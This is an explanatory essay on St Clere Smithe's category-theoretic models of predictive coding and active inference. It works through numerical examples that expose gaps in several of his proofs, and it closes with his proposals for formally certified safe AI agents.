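In the chain from x to y to z, with z = 3, let a be the estimate of x and b the estimate of y. The stacked system moves b down the gradient (b − 3) + b/2 and a down the gradient 2a − b. It settles at a = 1 and b = 2, which are the exact posterior means.

*Compositional Active Inference II* presents this system as gradient descent on the sum of the two layers' losses, but its proof leaves out a term. The first layer takes its observations from the second, so b also affects the first layer's loss and adds b − a to the gradient. A system that included this term would settle somewhere else:

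| What the system minimises | Estimate of x | Estimate of y |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's own loss, by changing its own estimate | 1 | 2 |
| The sum of the layers' losses | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| The free energy of the whole chain | 1 | 2 |

The sum gives the wrong answer because it counts the expectations about y twice, once in the second layer's prior and again in the first layer's model of how x produces y. For this chain, counting N(0, 2) twice has the same effect on the estimates as using N(0, 1), the mistaken prior from the earlier example. So the circuit works here, but the theorem incorrectly describes it as descent on the total loss.

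The thesis explains more carefully how losses add up. There, the divergence composes strictly, so the divergence for a whole chain, with the intermediate variables kept, equals the sum of its layers' divergences. Free energy composes only laxly, so the layers' free energies add up to the whole chain's free energy plus a leftover term. With two layers, this term is the average of −log p(y) over the second layer's posterior for y. In the example, the exact posterior gives the whole chain a free energy of about 2.97, while the layers' free energies add up to about 5.40.

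Because of laxness, one can't judge a composite system by adding up the scores of its parts. Moving the estimates from (1, 2) to (0.75, 1.5) lowers the sum by 0.25 but raises the free energy of the whole chain by about 0.19. To compare two stacked models, or to train one as a unit, a modeller has to keep track of the leftover term wherever two parts connect.

The thesis also no longer requires a doctrine to preserve identity channels. An identity channel adds no noise, so its covariance is zero and the Laplace energy is undefined. Under the weaker requirement, a stage that passes its input on unchanged does not have to become a plain wire in the circuit.

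## Action, homeostasis and systems made of systems

A predictive coding circuit revises its estimates of the world but cannot change the world. In *Polynomial Life*, St Clere Smithe adds action by putting a statistical model behind a polynomial interface. The model predicts the system's own configuration together with the input it will receive, and the system acts by sampling a configuration from this prediction.

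### Games over a polynomial

Each observation in this model is a pair of a configuration and an input available in that configuration. A game over a polynomial p is a statistical game whose observations are these pairs.

The eye with interface y^2 + y has three such pairs. Suppose its model has two causes, day and night, with these predictions:

| Cause | Open, bright | Open, dark | Closed, trivial input |
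|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Night | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the eye gives day and night equal probability, it opens with probability 0.55. If it opens and the input is bright, Bayes' rule raises the probability of day to 8/9, and the eye opens at the next step with probability 0.82.

St Clere Smithe's system updates on its actual configuration as well as on its input, which causes a problem when the eye closes. The eye closes because of a random draw, so its closing carries no information about the light. But the model links closed eyes with night, so the probability of day falls to 1/9, and to 1/65 if the eye closes again, even at noon. A modeller can avoid this by using only the probability of the input given the configuration. The probability of day then stays at 1/2 when the eye is closed, and rises to 0.64 when the eye is open and receives bright.

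### Active inference doctrines

The games over p form a category. A map from one game to another is a function f from the causes of the first to the causes of the second, such that each cause x gives the same predictions as f(x). For every interface p, an active inference doctrine turns each game over p into an open Markov process on p, which is an open dynamical system with random updates, and turns maps between games into maps between systems. Wiring games together and then converting the result must agree with converting the games and then wiring the systems, and the same goes for placing them side by side.

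Proposition 4.12 of *Polynomial Life* states that the Laplace doctrine extends to active inference. The paper gives two sentences in place of a proof. The first states that a map between games becomes the same map between the state spaces of their systems, and the second begins "One then checks".

This fails even for a passive sensor that receives a real number. Suppose one model has a cause x with prior N(0, 1) and predicts the reading 2x, with noise of variance 1. Another has a cause b with prior N(0, 4) and predicts the reading b, with the same noise. Setting b = 2x turns the first into the second, so they are the same model in different units. Suppose also that both estimates start at 0, the reading is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first Laplace system moves x to 0.4, which corresponds to b = 0.8, while the second moves b to 0.2. Both approach b = 1.6, but at different speeds, so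 doubling does not map one system to the other. Dividing each gradient by the second derivative of the energy fixes this example, since both systems then move to b = 0.16.

The proposition is also limited because the Laplace doctrine covers only vectors of real numbers, and the eye's three pairs do not form such a space. The extension therefore excludes simple interfaces whose available inputs change, which were a main reason for using polynomials.

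### A prior as a goal

A strong enough prior can serve as a goal. In St Clere Smithe's example of homeostasis, a system senses a quantity such as temperature or blood pH and can move around to sample different values. Its prior is a narrow distribution centred on the acceptable range. In an ordinary statistical game the prior belongs to the context, so in his July 2021 talk he defines "games with goals", which attach a prior to the game itself.

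Suppose an animal has the prior N(37, 0.01) for its temperature, and a sensor with noise of variance 1 gives a reading of 30. The updated mean is an average of 37 and 30, weighted by the precisions 100 and 1:

(100 × 37 + 1 × 30) / 101 ≈ 36.93.

The belief has hardly moved. With a prior variance of 100, the weights are 0.01 and 1, and the belief moves to 30.07. The free energy that remains after the best possible update is −log p(y), which gives the following comparison:

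| Prior | Belief after a reading of 30 | Lowest free energy at 30 | Lowest free energy at 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(37, 0.01) | 36.93 | 25.18 | 0.92 |
| N(37, 100) | 30.07 | 3.47 | 3.23 |

Moving somewhere that gives a reading of 37 reduces an animal's free energy by 24.26 if it has the narrow prior, but by only 0.24 if it has the broad one. Perception cannot produce either reduction because, as *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* points out, only a system that acts can change which observations it gets.

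St Clere Smithe warns against a perfectly certain prior. With zero variance, the belief would stay at 37 whatever the reading, and the system's actions would no longer depend on the actual temperature. The narrow prior has a milder form of this problem. A reading of 30 gives a belief of 36.93 and a reading of 44 gives 37.07, so an animal that chooses its configuration from its belief has to make opposite movements in response to beliefs only 0.14 degrees apart. The prediction error, about 7 degrees in either direction, would be a much clearer signal, but the sampling rule does not use it. St Clere Smithe calls it "straightforward to show" that the system will try to stay in range, but gives no calculation.

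### Morphogenesis, autopoiesis and navigation

The other biological examples are sketches. For morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes shape, St Clere Smithe gives each of several cells a homeostasis game. Each cell senses the local concentration of a signalling molecule, and the wiring determines these concentrations from the positions of all the cells. Each cell's prior encodes the concentration it should find in its proper place, so the cells should arrange themselves into the target pattern by minimising free energy.

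They can do so only if their priors are compatible. Suppose two cells sense each other's signal, whose strength halves with every cell-width of distance. If both expect half strength, they can settle one cell-width apart. If one expects half strength and the other a quarter, no distance suits both. The sketch has no condition to rule out such conflicts.

Autopoiesis, the ability of a living thing to keep producing itself, remains an open problem in the paper. The system's goal would be something like "maintain my morphology", which refers to the system itself. St Clere Smithe does not know the best way to write this goal as a prior. One option he mentions is a prior against a configuration that represents the system's dissolution.

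In navigation, the system is uncertain about which places are connected. A narrow prior on one location makes it head there and learn the map on the way, while a broader prior favours exploration. St Clere Smithe extends this to abstract spaces. In a category whose objects are propositions and whose arrows are proofs, a system that starts at A with its goal at C might follow an arrow from A to B and then one from B to C, and this path is a proof of C from A.

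The correspondence between paths and proofs is standard in categorical logic. St Clere Smithe conjectures that it may explain why the brain seems to use the same mechanisms for spatial and abstract problems, and his thesis repeats the idea as a direction for future work. But the hard part of a proof is finding the path, and a prior on the destination doesn't provide a way to find it.

### A corporation and its employees

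St Clere Smithe also wants to build a model for a corporation out of the models of its employees. A wiring from the employees' joint interface p to the corporation's interface q should turn a game over p into a game over q. This works for configurations because the wiring's forward part turns a prediction about what the employees do into one about what the corporation does. But the backward part maps the corporation's inputs to the employees' inputs, and the joint model needs the reverse, since it has to predict the corporation's inputs from the inputs its employees expect.

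For example, a firm can receive a large or a small order, and the wiring passes both to a clerk as "order". The clerk's model assigns probability 0.9 to an order and 0.1 to a query. The model doesn't determine how to split the 0.9 between large and small orders, and no input of the firm corresponds to a query. A prior over the firm's inputs would settle the split, but neither the wiring nor the clerk's model contains one. Employees also predict each other. If the clerk's model assigns probability 0.9 to the buyer restocking, and the buyer's own model assigns 0.2, the firm's model has to reconcile the two somehow.

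The sources do not fill this gap. *Polynomial Life* defines the category of games for each interface but not how a wiring affects that category, and then states that the wiring yields predictions for the corporation and updates for its members. In the talk, St Clere Smithe calls the missing part "slightly intricate" and leaves it out. Without it, the definition of an active inference doctrine is incomplete, because a doctrine has to respect wirings between games. A later slide in the talk lists a corporation's internal model and goals among the open questions. His thesis describes the doctrines it develops as "inherently perceptual" and lists action and societies of agents among its future directions.

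Some systems live inside others without being parts of them, as bacteria do in a gut. St Clere Smithe describes these with nested polynomials, in which each inner configuration belongs to an outer configuration and each inner input belongs to a compatible outer input. A bacterium's possible shapes and sensations can then depend on the state of the gut, and the description includes the bacterium's position. He leaves repeated nesting and doctrines for nested systems to future work.

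### Whether every bounded system infers

A doctrine maps games to systems. The free energy principle, in its strongest form, suggests that, conversely, any system with a boundary can be read as performing inference on some model. St Clere Smithe notes that this is controversial. Its supporters usually look for the model in systems at a non-equilibrium steady state, where the system's statistics stay constant while it keeps exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings.

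Different models can give the same dynamics, so watching a system cannot reveal which model it uses, or whether it uses one at all. Take a system that receives a number y and changes its state x by λ(y − 2x) at each step. It is the Laplace system for a model with prior N(0, 1) on x in which y is x plus noise of variance 1, and also for a model with prior N(0, 2) in which y is 1.5x plus noise of variance 1.5. Yet y has a variance of 2 under the first model and 6 under the second.

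St Clere Smithe conjectures that there is nevertheless a canonical choice. Let D be a doctrine, and let C assign a game to each system. C is left adjoint to D if, for every system s and game g, the maps from C(s) to g correspond one to one, in a consistent way, with the maps from s to D(g). Any map from s to a system that plays a game would then factor through C(s). In the talk he expects something like this to work for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes, noisy systems that drift back towards a mean, and adds "But I haven't proved it yet." In the thesis, two years later, he still only hopes for the adjunction, and writes that it would be an important step towards establishing the principle's universality, or the conditions that any successor must meet.

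Under the definitions in *Polynomial Life*, even a proof would establish less than this suggests. An adjoint determines each canonical game only up to isomorphism, and maps between games ignore their update channels and losses. Two games with the same predictions are therefore isomorphic, even if one rewards accurate inference and the other penalises it. One could allow only free energy games, but that would assume what the principle is supposed to show, that natural systems have this loss function.

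A related question is whether a brain's model has to mirror its environment. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* reports that standard treatments of free energy now largely accept their critics' view that it need not, and quotes one in which hidden and external states "may or may not be isomorphic". The paper itself holds that a brain need not contain a generative model, only behave in a way that one could interpret as using one. On that reading, "every bounded system infers" means that every bounded system can be interpreted as inferring, and the example above can be interpreted in at least two ways.

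### Agents as controllers

In *Structured Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe (2024) returns to action with a different construction. He says current accounts have no standard way to describe an agent whose interface changes, as when it gets on a bicycle. Active inference usually encodes an agent's plan in its prior, and in his earlier thesis he called it "unnecessarily crude" to hide so much information in a single distribution.

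In the new construction, a generative model is a stochastic system on a polynomial interface p. The model's outputs are now observations, and its inputs are the agent's actions. The available actions depend on what the agent observes, whereas in *Polynomial Life* the available sensations depend on what the agent does. For instance, if a robot sees a closed door, it might be able to open it or wait, and if it sees an open door, it might be able to enter, close it or wait. The interface is then y^2 + y^3.

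An agent consists of such a model and a controller for it. The controller's states are probability distributions over the model's states, so they represent the agent's beliefs. The controller's interface is [p, y], whose configurations are the sections of p. At each moment the controller outputs one section, which picks an action for every possible observation. The robot has 2 × 3 = 6 sections. Connecting the controller to the model gives a closed system, which the agent can run forward to predict the results of its actions.

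If some observation leaves no action available, as checkmate does in chess, p has no sections and the agent cannot have a controller. The modeller has to add a "do nothing" action, much as the closed coin jar needed a trivial input. The definition fixes only the types of the maps, so a controller that ignores every observation still counts as an agent, although St Clere Smithe intends one that infers by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by minimising expected free energy.

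The same abstract fills the gap in the corporation example by having the modeller supply the missing maps. A "manager" is an agent with places for lower-level agents. It has its own state and predicts the group's observation from its members' observations. It also has a map from the group's observation back to what each member observes, and a policy that combines the members' actions into one for the group. To model a corporation, the modeller must therefore specify a model of the management as well as the employees' models and a wiring. St Clere Smithe also sketches "meta-agents", whose actions change an agent's structure or interface.

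### The hope for safe AI

St Clere Smithe presents the construction as a step towards safe artificial agents, partly because a computer could type-check their policies. A plan to enter while the door is closed is not a valid sequence of actions, so a checker would reject it before the robot moved. Type-checking excludes only impossible plans, so to guard against harmful ones he proposes stating goals and constraints as logical formulas about systems, and allowing an agent to pursue a goal only once it is certified safe "within bounds". A manager could then pass formal specifications down to the agents below it.

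The abstract, which is "an announcement of work in progress" with a full paper to follow, has no worked example of such a certificate and leaves the details of the logic to the reader and an existing textbook. Any guarantee would also concern the agent's generative model. St Clere Smithe notes that this model may differ considerably from the process that produces the agent's observations, so a policy that is provably safe in the model can still be unsafe in the world.

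In a February 2025 comment on *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), St Clere Smithe still cited this abstract for his account of what an agent is. By then he worked at VERSES, a company whose chief scientist is Karl Friston, the main proponent of the free energy principle. His next paper, *AutoBayes* (St Clere Smithe and Perin, 2025), is about inference. It sets out a way to build statistical models from parts and to derive each model's inversion and loss function from those of its parts. The method keeps the intermediate variables when joining two models, which avoids a computationally demanding averaging step. The paper leaves the implementation to future work.

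Others also apply category theory to AI safety. *Structured Active Inference* credits its idea of safety certification to the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to Baez, the programme has £59 million and supports work by Myers, Libkind and Spivak on modelling the environments in which AI systems operate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomial functors to describe the interfaces of agents built on large language models and to verify safety properties of how they are connected. To its authors' knowledge, it is the first work to do so for such agents, although St Clere Smithe had already proposed polynomial interfaces for artificial agents that call other software.
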